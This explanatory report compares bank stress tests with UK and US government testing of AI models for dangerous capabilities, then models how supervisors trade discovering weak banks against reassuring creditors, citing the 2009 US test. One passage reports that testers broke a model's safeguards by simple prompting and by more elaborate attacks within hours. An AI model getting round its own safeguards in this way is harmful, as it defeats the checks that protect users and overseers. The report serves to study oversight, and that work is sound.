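# Reassurance and discovery in government safety tests: bank stress tests and AI model testing

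## What do bank stress tests and government AI tests do, and what are they for?

A bank stress test estimates how much capital a bank would have left after a specified hypothetical downturn. Capital is the bank's own funds, which absorb its losses. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, made the method famous in 2009, during the global financial crisis, and supervisors in Europe, Canada, Australia and elsewhere have since adopted it. Government testing of artificial intelligence (AI) is much newer. Since November 2023, a British body now called the AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested leading AI models for abilities that could cause serious harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. A US body at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) does similar work.

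In bank stress tests and government AI tests, a public body examines a private firm's product for people who cannot examine it themselves. Officials may do this to find problems or to reassure people who fear there are problems. A test that serves one of these purposes well can serve the other badly.

### How a stress test works

Banks fund most of their assets with borrowed money. Suppose a bank has assets worth $100 billion and owes $94 billion to depositors and other creditors. The remaining $6 billion is its capital. Some assets are riskier than others: a loan to a struggling property developer is riskier than a government bond. Regulators therefore weight each asset by its risk and add up the results. If the weighted total is $60 billion, the bank's capital ratio, capital divided by risk-weighted assets, is 6/60, or 10%. Suppose the required minimum is 4.5%, the floor that the international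 Basel III rules set for the best-quality capital.

The supervisors now write a scenario in which unemployment rises, house prices fall and borrowers default over the next two or three years. They estimate that in that time the bank would lose 8 on its loans and securities and earn 5 from its ordinary business. The net loss of 3 would leave it with 3 of capital. If its weighted assets stay at 60, its ratio would be 5%, and it passes.

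It passes by a small margin. The 4.5% minimum equals 2.7 of capital, so the bank can absorb a net loss of at most 3.3.

| Net loss in the scenario | Capital left | Capital ratio | Against a 4.5% minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | 4.4 | 7.3% | above |
| 3.0 | 3.0 | 5.0% | above |
| 3.3 | 2.7 | 4.5% | exactly on it |
| 3.5 | 2.5 | 4.2% | below |
| 4.5 | 1.5 | 2.5% | below |

If the supervisors assume a slightly deeper recession, in which the bank loses 8.5 on its loans instead of 8, its net loss becomes 3.5 and it fails the test. The bank has the same loans and managers in both cases, so the result changes only because the assumed losses are about 6% higher.

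The estimate of profits matters as much as the estimate of losses. In *Stress Testing in Wartime and in Peacetime*, Schuermann (2016), who helped design the first US stress test, compared four real tests by the share of projected losses that projected profits would cover. The average share ran from 44% in the harshest test to 80% in the mildest. With losses of 8, the example bank would end with a ratio of about 2.5% if profits covered 44% of them and 7.3% if they covered 80%. The real averages come from different banks in different years, so the gap between them isn't due only to how strict the supervisors were, but it shows roughly how much the profit estimate can change the result.

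Supervisors must also choose what to stress. Even after settling on a recession of a given rarity, say one in a hundred, they can choose among many equally likely recessions, each of which hurts different banks. A collapse in house prices, for example, does little to a bank that holds few mortgages. The US scenario of 2009 had three variables (economic growth, unemployment and house prices). By 2014 US supervisors were specifying 28, and for the six largest banks they added a separate shock to trading positions, which had about 24,000 parameters in 2015. More variables cover more weaknesses, but supervisors still have to choose the value of each one.

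Whoever sets the scenario largely determines the result, at least for banks near the pass mark. A bank with a very large capital cushion will pass any plausible scenario, and a very weak one will fail nearly all of them. For the banks in between, "passed" means "passed this scenario, under these models". The Federal Reserve acknowledged this in 2009 when it called its estimates a "what-if" exercise and not forecasts.

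### Solvency, liquidity and runs

A bank is solvent if its assets are worth more than its debts, and liquid if it can pay everyone who wants their money today. The example bank is still solvent after the harsher scenario because it has 2.5 of capital left, although that is below its required minimum. But a solvent bank can still run out of cash, because it makes long-term loans with money it borrows a day at a time.

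Diamond and Dybvig (1983), in *Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity*, showed how this mismatch can destroy a sound bank. Their argument applies to the example bank even before any recession. Its assets are worth 100 if it holds them until the borrowers repay, but suppose they would fetch only 85 in a hurried sale. It owes 94, and it pays people in the order in which they arrive. On an ordinary day, the bank pays the few depositors who need cash, and everyone else does best to leave their money in the bank. But a depositor who expects all the others to withdraw does best to hurry to the front of the queue, because the first 85 of claims will be paid in full and the last 9 will get nothing. If everyone reasons this way, the bank has to sell its assets for 85 and fails, although it was solvent by a margin of 6 that morning. Either calm or panic can come about because people expect it.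 Government deposit insurance removes the panic from the model, since an insured depositor loses nothing by waiting, but large creditors often have no such insurance.

Bank supervisors therefore have to consider what people believe about a bank as well as what is on its balance sheet. A public statement that a bank is sound can stop a run if people believe it, and a statement that the bank is weak can start one. Feldberg and Metrick (2021) warn in *Stress Tests and Policy* that when a crisis is approaching, one particularly bad published result "could spark a panic".

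### Who tests AI models, and how they get them

The British government launched the AI Safety Institute (AISI) at an international summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. In *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, the government argued for a public tester because companies' own safety research followed no common standard, and because only governments hold the sensitive knowledge needed to test for threats to national security. In July 2026, the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* moved AISI from the science ministry to the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of government. AISI says it has a budget of £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff.

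The American body began as the US AI Safety Institute, which NIST, part of the Commerce Department, set up after a 2023 executive order by President Biden. Under President Trump it became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. Its name changed again in autumn 2026, and its job, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, is now to test for "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". Most of the work discussed below appeared under the name CAISI, so this report uses that name throughout.

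Both institutes obtain models by voluntary agreement. AISI describes "ongoing voluntary collaborations" with Anthropic and OpenAI. CAISI announced agreements with the same two companies in August 2024 and later renegotiated them to reflect the new administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. In May 2026 it added agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. The agreements allow pre-deployment testing, in which outsiders examine a model before its general release. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models that were still unreleased, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

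Bank supervisors can use statutory powers to demand data and confidential internal documents, though Feldberg and Metrick point out that even then, bankers always know more about their own business. An AI tester who depends on the developer's consent, by contrast, has to negotiate for access, such as enough time with the model or a version with its protections switched off. Open-weight models are the exception, because their developers publish the trained model for anyone to download. CAISI could assess GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in this form in June 2026, without Z.ai's consent.

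Government testers in both banking and AI can compare competing firms. Schuermann calls this the only informational advantage a supervisor has over the banks. AISI had tested more than 30 advanced models by December 2025, when it published its first public overview, and no single developer is likely to have had that kind of access to its rivals' unreleased work.

The tests fall into two main kinds. In tests of dangerous capabilities, testers try to find out what a model could do for someone with bad intentions if nothing stood in the way. The AI Safety Institute (2024) listed the methods: question sets that a computer can mark, long probing by experts, experiments that compare people who have the model's help with people who have only an internet search, and trials in which the model works through a long task on its own. Between 2021 and 2023, the accuracy of the models AISI tried on an early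 set of 101 microbiology questions rose from about 5% to 60%. For tests like these, developers often supply CAISI with models that have reduced or removed safeguards, because a model that refuses to answer may still know the answer.

In a test of safeguards, testers leave in place the training, filters and access rules that a developer uses to prevent misuse, and try to get past them. Before the 2023 summit, AISI did this with Faculty AI, a British company. Simple prompting defeated one model's safeguards at once, and more sophisticated techniques took a couple of hours. Those models are long obsolete. The tester decides how long to keep attacking, and that time helps determine how severe the test is, as the depth of the recession does in a bank stress test. Safeguards that survive two hours of attack by a novice may not survive two weeks of attack by an expert.

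Some tests do a little of both. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes 600 chemistry questions that the company Scale AI developed with CAISI, each of which could have a harmless or harmful use. Scale ran about 30 models on them. The models were typically right about half the time, and the best was right about 67% of the time. The researchers were more surprised that models mostly answered the questions they recognised as potentially dangerous.

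### Discovery and reassurance

A test aimed at discovery looks for faults that the tester, the tested firm or the public did not know of. The tester wants those who can act on a fault to do so, such as a bank that must raise capital, a developer that must repair a filter, a minister who may need a new law, or sometimes a public that needs a warning. AISI describes this aim when it says its work with Anthropic and OpenAI helps governments understand the risks and helps developers strengthen their systems.

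Testers who aim to reassure want to change outsiders' behaviour by showing them that the tested thing is sound. They may want a depositor to leave her money in the bank, an investor to buy its shares, or a hospital to adopt an AI system. The Federal Reserve (2009) had this aim when it broke with its usual secrecy and published its stress test results, believing that clarity would help in "reducing uncertainty and restoring confidence".

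A false pass is a favourable result for something that is unsound. It is a failure for a tester trying to find problems, but it may serve a tester trying to reassure people for as long as nobody discovers the error. Certification is an official statement, explicit or implied, that the tested thing is safe enough to use. Even if a tester says it does not certify what it tests, as AISI does, the public may still take its results as certification.

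Officials often want both reassurance and discovery from a test, and they seldom say which matters more. Three clues are how hard the scenario is, whether anyone can fail, and what the tester publishes.

A tester looking for faults has good reason to go beyond likely scenarios. Feldberg and Metrick suggest that outside a crisis supervisors could make their scenarios "very scary and tough", because the point is to learn. A tester who wants to reassure outsiders needs a scenario severe enough for them to find credible, but not so severe that it fails banks nobody can repair. Schuermann advises looking at the resulting damage as well as the scenario, because a severe downturn that barely reduces any bank's capital is hard to believe and may increase distrust. For AI models, the equivalent questions are how long the attackers had, how skilled they were, and whether they had access to the model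 without its protections.

A bank or an AI model can fail a test only if there is a pass mark, which testers should preferably set before they see the results. Bank stress tests have a fixed minimum, but it doesn't prevent supervisors from choosing a convenient scenario. If they already know the example bank's books, they can still choose between a recession that leaves it above the minimum, at 5%, and one that leaves it below, at 4.2%. AI tests mostly lack even a minimum. Nobody has set a rule, for example, that a model fails if it answers 67% of a set of chemistry questions correctly. Tests without a pass mark can still serve discovery, provided the testers report what they find to people who can use it. But if the public learns only that government experts examined a model and that it then went on sale, it will sound as if the model passed, even though no result would have counted as a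 failure.

Publication is the least straightforward of the three. Bank examiners normally keep their findings secret so that bankers will keep talking frankly, as Feldberg and Metrick explain, whereas results published for each bank by name are meant for outsiders. By that standard, AISI leaned towards discovery for its first two years, when it shared results mainly inside government and with the companies, according to the AI Security Institute's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* (2025) then listed building trust among the reasons for going public. But in the report itself, AISI said that capabilities were improving rapidly in every area it had tested, which is hardly reassuring, and a tester can publish bad news so that people will act on it.

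Publishing a test's method is a separate decision from publishing its results. AISI keeps the details of its tests confidential to prevent manipulation, and bank supervisors worry that banks would game a model they could read. Secrecy about the method therefore helps discovery, but it makes reassurance harder, at least where people distrust the tester. Schuermann writes that supervisors had so little credibility in the crisis that they had to disclose enough for the market to "check the supervisors' math".

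Discovery and reassurance can support each other. Suppose the supervisors run the harsher scenario on the example bank, find its capital ratio at 4.2%, and announce that it is 0.2 percentage points short. If the bank raises the missing capital within a few weeks, its creditors have strong reason to be reassured, because the supervisors looked hard and reported what they found, and the shortfall is gone. The same can happen when testers break an AI model's safeguards before release, the developer repairs them, and the testers try again and fail.

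The effect of announcing a shortfall depends on whether someone will fill it. Suppose instead that private investors will not put up the missing 0.2 percentage points of capital and the state has not promised to. Announcing the 4.2% may then set off a run that makes the bank fail. A milder test scenario would let the supervisors truthfully announce 5%, but it would leave a weak bank open.

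## Why might a supervisor prefer a test that misses some weak banks?

A supervisor choosing between a harsh scenario and a mild one must weigh the damage from a run against the damage from a weak bank that stays open. In an example with 100 banks, creditors know that 60 are sound and 40 are weak, but not which. They run on any bank they think is less than 75% likely to be sound. Each run does 10 units of damage to society. Each weak bank that stays open without repair does 6, because it may fail later. The example assumes for now that nobody has the money to repair a weak bank.

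Without a test, every bank looks 60% likely to be sound, so creditors run on all 100, at a cost of 1,000. If a test identifies every weak bank, creditors run on only those 40, at a cost of 400. If the supervisor instead designs a test that all 60 sound banks and 20 of the weak ones pass, a bank that passes has a 60/80 chance of being sound, exactly 75%, so its creditors stay. Creditors run on the 20 banks that fail, which costs 200, and the 20 weak banks that pass cost another 120, for a total of 320.

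| False passes | Chance that a passing bank is sound | Runs | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 40 | 400 |
| 10 | 85.7% | 30 | 360 |
| 20 | 75% | 20 | 320 |
| 21 | 74.1% | 100 | 1,000 |
| 40 | 60% | 100 | 1,000 |

Each false pass saves 4, because it replaces a run that costs 10 with a weakness that costs 6. But the twenty-first false pass lowers creditors' confidence in every passing bank to below 75%, and they run on all of them.

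The supervisor doesn't have to deceive anyone. Creditors know that a quarter of the passing banks are weak, and they stay because a 75% chance that a bank is sound is good enough for them. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows how this works with a prosecutor and a judge. In its example, 30% of defendants are guilty, and the judge convicts anyone she thinks at least as likely to be guilty as innocent. The prosecutor always wants a conviction. He can choose how to investigate, but he must report the result honestly. If the investigation always uncovers the truth, the judge convicts 30% of defendants. The prosecutor gets the most convictions from an investigation that incriminates all the guilty and three in seven of the innocent, which is 30 guilty and 30 innocent people out of every 100 defendants. The judge therefore convicts 60% of defendants, although she knows that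 70% are innocent and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions.

In both examples, the person making the decision ends up exactly on the borderline. If the creditors of passing banks were more than 75% confident, the supervisor could pass another weak bank. The test can't raise creditors' average confidence, which is still 60% when they are 75% confident in 80% of banks and have no confidence in the other 20%. But the supervisor can avoid making creditors more confident than necessary. A test that identifies every weak bank makes creditors 100% sure of the sound ones, 25 points more than they need to stay.

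Shapiro and Skeie (2013), in *Information Management in Banking Crises*, derive a borderline like this from what depositors stand to gain and lose. Suppose a depositor who waits is due $105 on each $100, and one who leaves now gets her $100 back. A sound bank always pays in full. A weak one pays in full in good times but only $65 in a downturn, which has a 50% chance of happening. If the bank is 75% likely to be sound, the depositor has a one-in-eight chance of losing $35 and a seven-in-eight chance of gaining $5, so on average she gains nothing by waiting. On these figures, the same is true for creditors of the 80 passing banks. If they had known which banks were sound, they could have earned a safe $5 per $100 at 60 of them. The supervisor therefore saves the 80 banks partly at the expense of creditors, by withholding information they would have used.

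### When to say nothing, and which weak banks to pass

In better times the supervisor may not need a test. If 80 of the 100 banks were sound, creditors would stay with all of them without any announcement, and the 20 weak banks would cost 6 each, or 120 in total. Naming the weak banks would cause 20 runs and cost 200.

Goldstein and Leitner (2013), in *Stress Tests and Information Disclosure*, reach the same conclusion with a different model. A bank suffers a loss if its cash falls below a critical level. It can protect itself by selling its risky assets for a fixed price, and investors pay the average value of all the banks that received the same grade. When the average bank is above the critical level, every bank can insure itself this way and the regulator need not disclose anything. Disclosure can even do harm, because nobody will insure a bank that everyone knows is weak. Economists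 call this the Hirshleifer effect. When the average bank is below the critical level, the market for this insurance breaks down, and the regulator does best by grouping all the strong banks with just enough weak ones to bring the group's average down to the critical level. Shapiro and Skeie likewise find that regulators run more informative tests when the market is pessimistic.

Some historical evidence suggests that withholding information about banks reduces withdrawals. After the national bank holiday of 1933, New York's state regulators stopped publishing the balance sheets of the banks they chartered, while the regulator of nationally chartered banks kept publishing theirs. Anderson and Copeland found that the state-chartered banks lost significantly fewer deposits that year, and that the difference disappeared in 1934, after federal deposit insurance began. That fits Diamond and Dybvig's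 account of deposit insurance. But the New York regulators withheld information about every bank, so the episode can't show how creditors would respond to a test they knew missed some weak banks.

So far all the weak banks have been alike. If they differ, the supervisor has to choose which of them to pass. Let the critical level be 1, and suppose there are ten strong banks with an expected value of 1.10 each. Their combined surplus of 1.0 lets the supervisor pass them with either 20 slightly weak banks (0.95 each) or five very weak ones (0.80 each) and keep the group's average at the critical level. Suppose that a slightly weak bank without insurance has a 60% chance of ending up below the critical level, and a very weak one 90%. Passing the 20 slightly weak banks then prevents 12 shortfalls on average, while passing the five very weak ones prevents 4.5. In this example the supervisor should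 pass the slightly weak banks, as common sense suggests.

But suppose that banks usually make moderate gains and occasionally suffer a huge loss, so that a slightly weak bank has only a 20% chance of a shortfall while a very weak one still has a 90% chance. The 20 slightly weak banks would then have four shortfalls on average, and the five very weak banks would have 4.5, so the supervisor prevents more shortfalls by passing the very weak banks and failing the slightly weak ones. Goldstein and Leitner show that the best rule depends on how much protection each bank needs compared with how much it lowers the average.

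Strong banks may object to this arrangement. A bank that knows it is strong won't sell at a price that reflects the average of a weak group, so the regulator needs several grades. *Persuasion and Matching* (Kolotilin, Corrao and Wolitzky, 2023) describes the resulting pattern, in which the regulator groups the weakest banks it wants to fund with the strongest ones. A weak bank could then do better than a stronger one, and a bank might even gain by getting rid of assets. When Goldstein and Leitner require that stronger banks always do better and rule out lotteries, the best rule is a familiar one, with failures at the bottom and one or more passing grades above. In some cases, only full disclosure is best.

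### What has to be true of runs and creditors

The advantage of false passes depends on creditors reacting suddenly. Suppose they instead withdrew money in proportion to their doubts, so that a bank 60% likely to be sound suffered 40% of the damage of a full run. Withdrawals from 100 untested banks would then do 400 of damage, the same as full runs on the 40 weak ones. Mixing weak banks with sound ones would not reduce the damage from withdrawals, and it would leave weak banks open. Goldstein and Leitner likewise emphasize that their results depend on a sudden loss at the critical level.

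Missing weak banks also makes sense only if a run does more damage than leaving a weak bank open. If a weak bank did 12 of damage by staying open, perhaps because its losses kept growing, each false pass would add 2 to the total damage and the supervisor should identify all 40 weak banks. In a crisis, a supervisor can only guess at both kinds of damage, and is likely to see the runs sooner than the slow losses.

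The supervisor also needs to control what creditors know. Suppose that, after the test has passed 60 sound banks and 20 weak ones, one sound bank opens its books and proves its health. That leaves 59 sound banks and 20 weak ones, so the chance that any one of them is sound falls from 75% to 74.7%, and creditors run on all 79. Goldstein and Leitner find that a regulator may therefore want to stop strong banks from revealing information, because a strong bank ignores the harm this does to the weak banks that shared its grade.

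The example also assumes that creditors decide independently. Goldstein and Leitner's model does too, because it has in effect a single audience, and they cite Inostroza and Pavan, among others, for the case of many creditors who must coordinate. In that case, as in Diamond and Dybvig's model, staying at 75% makes sense only for a creditor who expects the others to stay too. A public grade helps because all the creditors see it and know that the others have seen it, whereas sending each of them the same news in a private letter would not help.

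Even with a public grade, the supervisor has to guess how much confidence creditors need. Suppose they might need 80%. Passing only 15 weak banks gives exactly 80% confidence (60/75) and costs 340, compared with 320 for passing 20. But if the supervisor passes 20 and creditors do need 80%, they run on all the banks and the cost rises to 1,000. Passing 15 adds 20 to the cost, while passing 20 risks adding 680 to the expected 320, so the supervisor should pass 15 if it sees more than about a 3% chance that creditors need 80%. Uncertainty about creditors therefore pushes the supervisor towards finding more of the weak banks.

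### When nobody can hold the supervisor to its rule

The calculation assumes that the supervisor sticks to its plan to fail 20 banks. Suppose creditors believe in the plan and each looks only at the result for her own bank. The supervisor knows which banks are weak, and now has a reason to cheat, because if it passes all 40 of them, nobody runs and the cost falls from 320 to 240. But creditors can work this out and expect every weak bank to pass. They therefore learn nothing from a pass, their confidence returns to 60%, and they run on all 100 banks. The supervisor's freedom to bend the results raises the cost to 1,000, compared with 400 if it could hide nothing.

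Kamenica and Gentzkow rule out this problem by assuming that the sender of the information can't distort or conceal a result once it is in. They think this is reasonable where the law requires disclosure, or where researchers register a study's design before it starts, as with clinical trials. A supervisor can come close to meeting the assumption by publishing its scenario and pass mark before it sees any results, then publishing enough figures for outsiders to check them. This is harder if it keeps its models secret, a practice that Leitner and Williams analyse in *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests*.

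Creditors can also protect themselves by counting how many banks pass. If they know that exactly 40 of 100 banks are weak and the supervisor passes all 100, they can tell that some weak banks passed. A list with 20 failures is believable because a supervisor that has to fail 20 banks would rather fail weak ones than sound ones. In practice creditors don't know how many banks are weak, so a long list of passes might mean that the banks are in good shape.

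The supervisor may not need formal commitment if it cannot invent results. Arieli and Stewart (2026), in *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment*, study a sender who privately runs an unknown number of tests and publishes whichever genuine results it likes. The audience expects this selection and discounts for it. Suppose creditors know that the supervisor will test each bank twice and publish the better result. If a weak bank passes each test half the time, it passes at least one of them 75% of the time. Thirty weak banks then get through, confidence in a pass is 67%, and creditors run. The supervisor can correct for this by using a harder test that a weak bank passes only 29% of the time, so that about half the weak banks pass in two attempts. Arieli and Stewart prove that under fairly general conditions the sender does as well as it would with full commitment. Their proof requires every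 published result to be genuine, so it does not cover the supervisor with 40 false passes.

A supervisor may also find it hard to keep test results secret. Dogra and Rhee (2017), in *Optimal Stress Tests and Diversification*, consider tests that wrongly classify some sound banks as risky. Once the regulator has the results, it always does best to publish them. But banks that expect publication choose assets the regulator considers safe, and so become too similar. The regulator would do better to promise secrecy in advance, if banks would believe the promise.

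### Learning everything and announcing less

One reply is that the supervisor can both find weak banks and calm creditors, because what it announces need not match what it learns. It can run the harshest test in private, learn which 40 banks are weak, and announce that 80 have passed.

The reply is correct in Kamenica and Gentzkow's model, which treats choosing a test as choosing how much of the best available information to reveal. The cost is therefore 320 whether the supervisor runs a mild test or runs a harsh one and reports only part of the result. The harsh test also gives the supervisor a list of the 20 weak banks that passed.

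But a supervisor with such a list can also pass all 40 weak banks, and creditors know it. If they think there is a 10% chance that it has, they expect an average of 22 weak banks to have passed instead of 20. Their confidence falls to 73%, and they run. The supervisor can bring confidence back above 75% by announcing a rule that passes only 17 weak banks. As creditors grow more suspicious, it has to pass fewer still. Once they think there is a 50% chance that the supervisor is passing everyone, its rule has to fail every weak bank to keep confidence at 75%, and beyond that point no rule will stop the run. A supervisor who has run only a mild test is easier to believe, because it doesn't know which of the passing banks are weak and so has nothing to hide, but it also discovers fewer of the weak banks.

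Being vague about how the test works doesn't help the supervisor either if creditors can only run or stay. *Persuasion with Ambiguous Communication* (Cheng, Klibanoff and colleagues, 2026) studies whether a sender can gain by leaving the audience unsure which test produced the results, when the audience dislikes that kind of uncertainty. The sender sometimes gains if the audience has three or more actions to choose from, but never if it has only two.

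Knowing privately which banks are weak is of limited use to a supervisor who can't act on it. The 20 weak banks that passed each cause a loss of 6 whether or not the supervisor knows which ones they are.

### When someone can repair the weak banks

Now suppose the supervisor can have any weak bank repaired for 2, for example by adding capital. If it publicly identifies all 40 and has them repaired at once, nobody has a reason to run and the total cost is 80. The same test now serves both discovery and reassurance, because the supervisor no longer gains from false passes. Each one would leave a weakness costing 6 that it could have removed for 2.

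The conflict disappears when repairing a bank costs less than leaving it weak, which costs 6 here. If a repair costs 8, repairing all 40 weak banks would cost 320. The supervisor could instead repair 15, so that 75 of the 100 banks are sound, and not say which 25 are still weak. If creditors trust that it has done this, they stay at every bank, and the total cost is 270, with 120 for the repairs and 150 for the banks left weak. Goldstein and Leitner describe a similar policy, in which a regulator sometimes does best by giving money to strong banks as well as weak ones so that the market can't tell them apart.

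Creditors must also believe that the supervisor has the money for repairs. Suppose the repair cost is again 2, and creditors are unsure whether the supervisor can pay. Once it names a bank as weak, that bank's creditors stay only if they think a repair is at least 75% likely. If it names no banks and promises to repair the weak ones quietly, creditors stay if they think it at least 37.5% likely that the supervisor can pay, because any given bank is already 60% likely to be sound. Between these two figures, naming the weak banks causes runs that the quiet promise would prevent. If the money exists, the quiet repairs cost 80. If it doesn't, all 40 weak banks stay open at a cost of 240, and creditors have relied on a promise the supervisor couldn't keep. Above 75%, the supervisor can name every weak bank without causing runs.

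### The supervisor's reputation

A supervisor may leave a weak bank alone to protect its own reputation with creditors. Morrison and White (2013), as Shapiro and Skeie summarise them, argue that a regulator may decline to close a bank it knows to be in danger because the closure would make people doubt the regulator's ability to tell healthy banks from unhealthy ones.

In a variation on the example, closing one weak bank causes a run on all the others. Creditors initially think the supervisor is equally likely to be skilled or unskilled. Under a skilled supervisor 90% of banks are sound, and under an unskilled one 60% are, so creditors think any given bank is 75% likely to be sound and they stay. Weak banks are four times as common under unskilled supervisors, so when the supervisor closes one, creditors now think this supervisor is only 20% likely to be skilled. Their confidence in every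 other bank falls to 66%, and they run. A supervisor who foresees this will keep the weak bank open and accept the cost of 6.

Shapiro and Skeie focus on the supervisor's money rather than its skill. In their model, a regulator deals with two banks in turn, and outsiders don't know how much it costs the regulator to supply capital. Depositors at the second bank will run if they conclude from the first case that no capital is coming, and the bank's owners will take excessive risks if they conclude that it is. A regulator that could easily afford to rescue the first bank may therefore refuse to look tough, and one that can hardly afford a rescue may carry it out to look strong. They see the second pattern in Ireland, where the government guaranteed banks too large for it to support, and the guarantee prevented runs until help came from the European Union. In later work on stress tests, Shapiro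 and Zeng find that concern for reputation can push a regulator towards a soft test that encourages banks to lend or a tough one that discourages them from taking risks.

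## Why did the US test of 2009 calm markets when the European tests of 2010 and 2011 did not?

Early in 2009, investors could not tell how much more the largest American banks would lose. The new Obama administration wanted the banks to start lending again. Ross, Rhee and Metrick (2015), in *Guarantees and Capital Infusions in Response to Financial Crises C*, write that the Treasury first had to raise public confidence that the banks could withstand even a very bad recession. In late February the Federal Reserve and the other federal bank supervisors began the Supervisory Capital Assessment Program, a test of the 19 largest bank holding companies, which held two-thirds of the assets in the US banking system. They published the results on 7 May, and confidence in the banks improved.

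European supervisors also hoped to reassure investors when they published results for 91 banks in July 2010 and 90 banks in July 2011. But Ireland's banks needed a rescue within months of passing the 2010 test, and the Belgian-French bank Dexia needed one within three months of passing the 2011 test.

### The US test and the money behind it

The American supervisors used two scenarios. One followed the consensus forecast. In the other, called "more adverse", the economy shrank by 3.3% in 2009, house prices fell by 22%, and unemployment averaged 8.9% in 2009 and 10.3% in 2010. Each firm estimated its losses and income in both scenarios. The supervisors gave the firms a range of loss rates for each type of loan, such as 18–20% for credit cards and 21–28% for subprime mortgages in the more adverse scenario, and firms had to provide evidence for using a different rate. The supervisors then compared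 the firms' estimates with their own benchmarks and set the final figures.

A firm needed no more capital if, even in the more adverse scenario, it would end 2010 with Tier 1 capital of at least 6% and common equity of at least 4% of its risk-weighted assets. Tier 1 capital includes ordinary shares and some other instruments, such as preferred shares. Common equity is the part of Tier 1 capital that absorbs losses first.

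*The Supervisory Capital Assessment Program* (Federal Reserve, 2009) estimated that in the more adverse scenario the 19 firms would lose $599 billion over two years, on top of about $400 billion they had lost since mid-2007. They would lose 9.1% of their loans, a higher rate than in the worst years of the 1930s. Income and existing reserves would cover $363 billion of the losses. Nine firms had enough capital. The other ten had a combined shortfall of $185 billion at the end of 2008, but the supervisors reduced this to $75 billion to account for the capital those firms had since raised or arranged and their better-than-assumed earnings in the first quarter of 2009.

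| Firm ($ billion) | Shortfall at end of 2008 | Credit for later actions and earnings | Shortfall announced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank of America | 46.5 | 12.7 | 33.9 |
| Wells Fargo | 17.3 | 3.6 | 13.7 |
| GMAC | 6.7 | −4.8 | 11.5 |
| Citigroup | 92.6 | 87.1 | 5.5 |
| Regions | 2.9 | 0.4 | 2.5 |
| SunTrust | 3.4 | 1.3 | 2.2 |
| KeyCorp | 2.5 | 0.6 | 1.8 |
| Morgan Stanley | 8.3 | 6.5 | 1.8 |
| Fifth Third | 2.6 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
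| PNC | 2.3 | 1.7 | 0.6 |
| Total | 185.0 | 110.4 | 74.6 |

Citigroup accounts for almost four-fifths of the credit. Two-thirds of that came from an offer, announced in February, to exchange preferred shares for common ones. Such an exchange brings in no new money, but it gives a bank more of the capital that absorbs losses first.

The supervisors named each firm and published about two dozen figures for it, including its projected losses on each main type of loan. The Congressional Oversight Panel (2009), which Congress set up to monitor the bank rescue, called this release of information unprecedented.

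The ten firms had 30 days to write a plan for raising the capital and six months to carry it out. Supervisors encouraged them to find private investors. A firm could also apply to the Treasury's Capital Assistance Program, which would buy preferred shares that could turn into common equity if the firm needed it. The Treasury already held $216 billion of preferred shares in the 19 firms and would consider swapping some of them for the new kind.

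Officials described the test as a way both to strengthen the banks and to inform investors. Geithner (2009), in *Statement from Treasury Secretary Tim Geithner*, discussed the capital programme and the test results together, and said the tests would help ensure that banks had enough capital and would let markets judge how strong the banks were. Four days after the results, Bernanke (2009), then chairman of the Federal Reserve, said in *The Supervisory Capital Assessment Program* that the objective was to make sure the firms could absorb losses and stay well capitalised in a worse recession than people expected.

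The Treasury made no investments through the Capital Assistance Program, although it gave GMAC more capital from its programme for the car industry. The promise could still have mattered because, like deposit insurance, it could prevent runs without being used.

### How much did the banks bargain?

Two days after the results, *Banks Won Concessions on Stress Tests* (Enrich, Fitzpatrick and Eckblad, 2009) reported in the Wall Street Journal that the Federal Reserve had cut some of the shortfalls by billions of dollars "following two weeks of intense bargaining". At least half of the banks objected to their preliminary results, according to Reuters (2009), which summarised the Journal's story. Wells Fargo's shortfall fell from $17.3 billion to $13.7 billion and Fifth Third's from $2.6 billion to $1.1 billion. Citigroup's fell from about $35 billion to $5.5 billion after its executives persuaded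 the Federal Reserve to count pending deals.

These figures look worse than they are. The Federal Reserve published the same before-and-after numbers for Wells Fargo and Fifth Third, and attributed the difference to the banks' capital raising and earnings. Citigroup's $35 billion does not appear in the published results, but its original shortfall of $92.6 billion minus the $58.1 billion share exchange is $34.5 billion. The Journal's figure was therefore probably the shortfall after the exchange, and the bargaining was probably about the remaining $29 billion of credit, which the Federal Reserve also disclosed. The New Republic's *Why The Final Stress-test Number Came Down* described the process as a series of case-by-case negotiations, but treated them as a minor concern because the government's report had summarised the outcome.

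But outsiders can check only the credits that the supervisors granted. They can't tell whether a bank that complained less would have received the same treatment, or whether bargaining had already affected the estimates behind the $185 billion. Banks had reason to argue over those estimates, because assuming 10% more income for the 19 firms would have added $36 billion before tax to what the firms had available to cover losses.

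Enrich and colleagues reported that the supervisors also used a different measure of capital from the one analysts and investors expected, and that this made the shortfalls much smaller. The ten firms that fell short had about $4.9 trillion of risk-weighted assets, so a pass mark of 5% common equity instead of 4% would have raised their combined shortfall by about $49 billion, to roughly $124 billion.

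Within months, unemployment was worse than in the test's more adverse scenario, although the supervisors had called the test deliberately stringent. Unemployment, one of the scenario's three main variables, averaged 9.3% in 2009, according to a table in CEBS's *Aggregate outcome of the 2010 EU wide stress test exercise* (2010), compared with 8.9% in the scenario. But output shrank by 2.4% instead of 3.3%, and in 2010 unemployment averaged 9.6%, below the scenario's 10.3%. The assumed loan losses were also harsher than the assumed unemployment rate would suggest, since they exceeded any in the previous nine decades of records.

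The wish to reassure may have made the test milder at several points, but the supervisors still told three of the country's largest banks, Bank of America, Citigroup and Wells Fargo, to increase their capital. Later events can't show whether they asked for the right amount, because although none of the 19 firms failed, the weakest had added capital since the test.

### Europe in 2010, and the Irish banks

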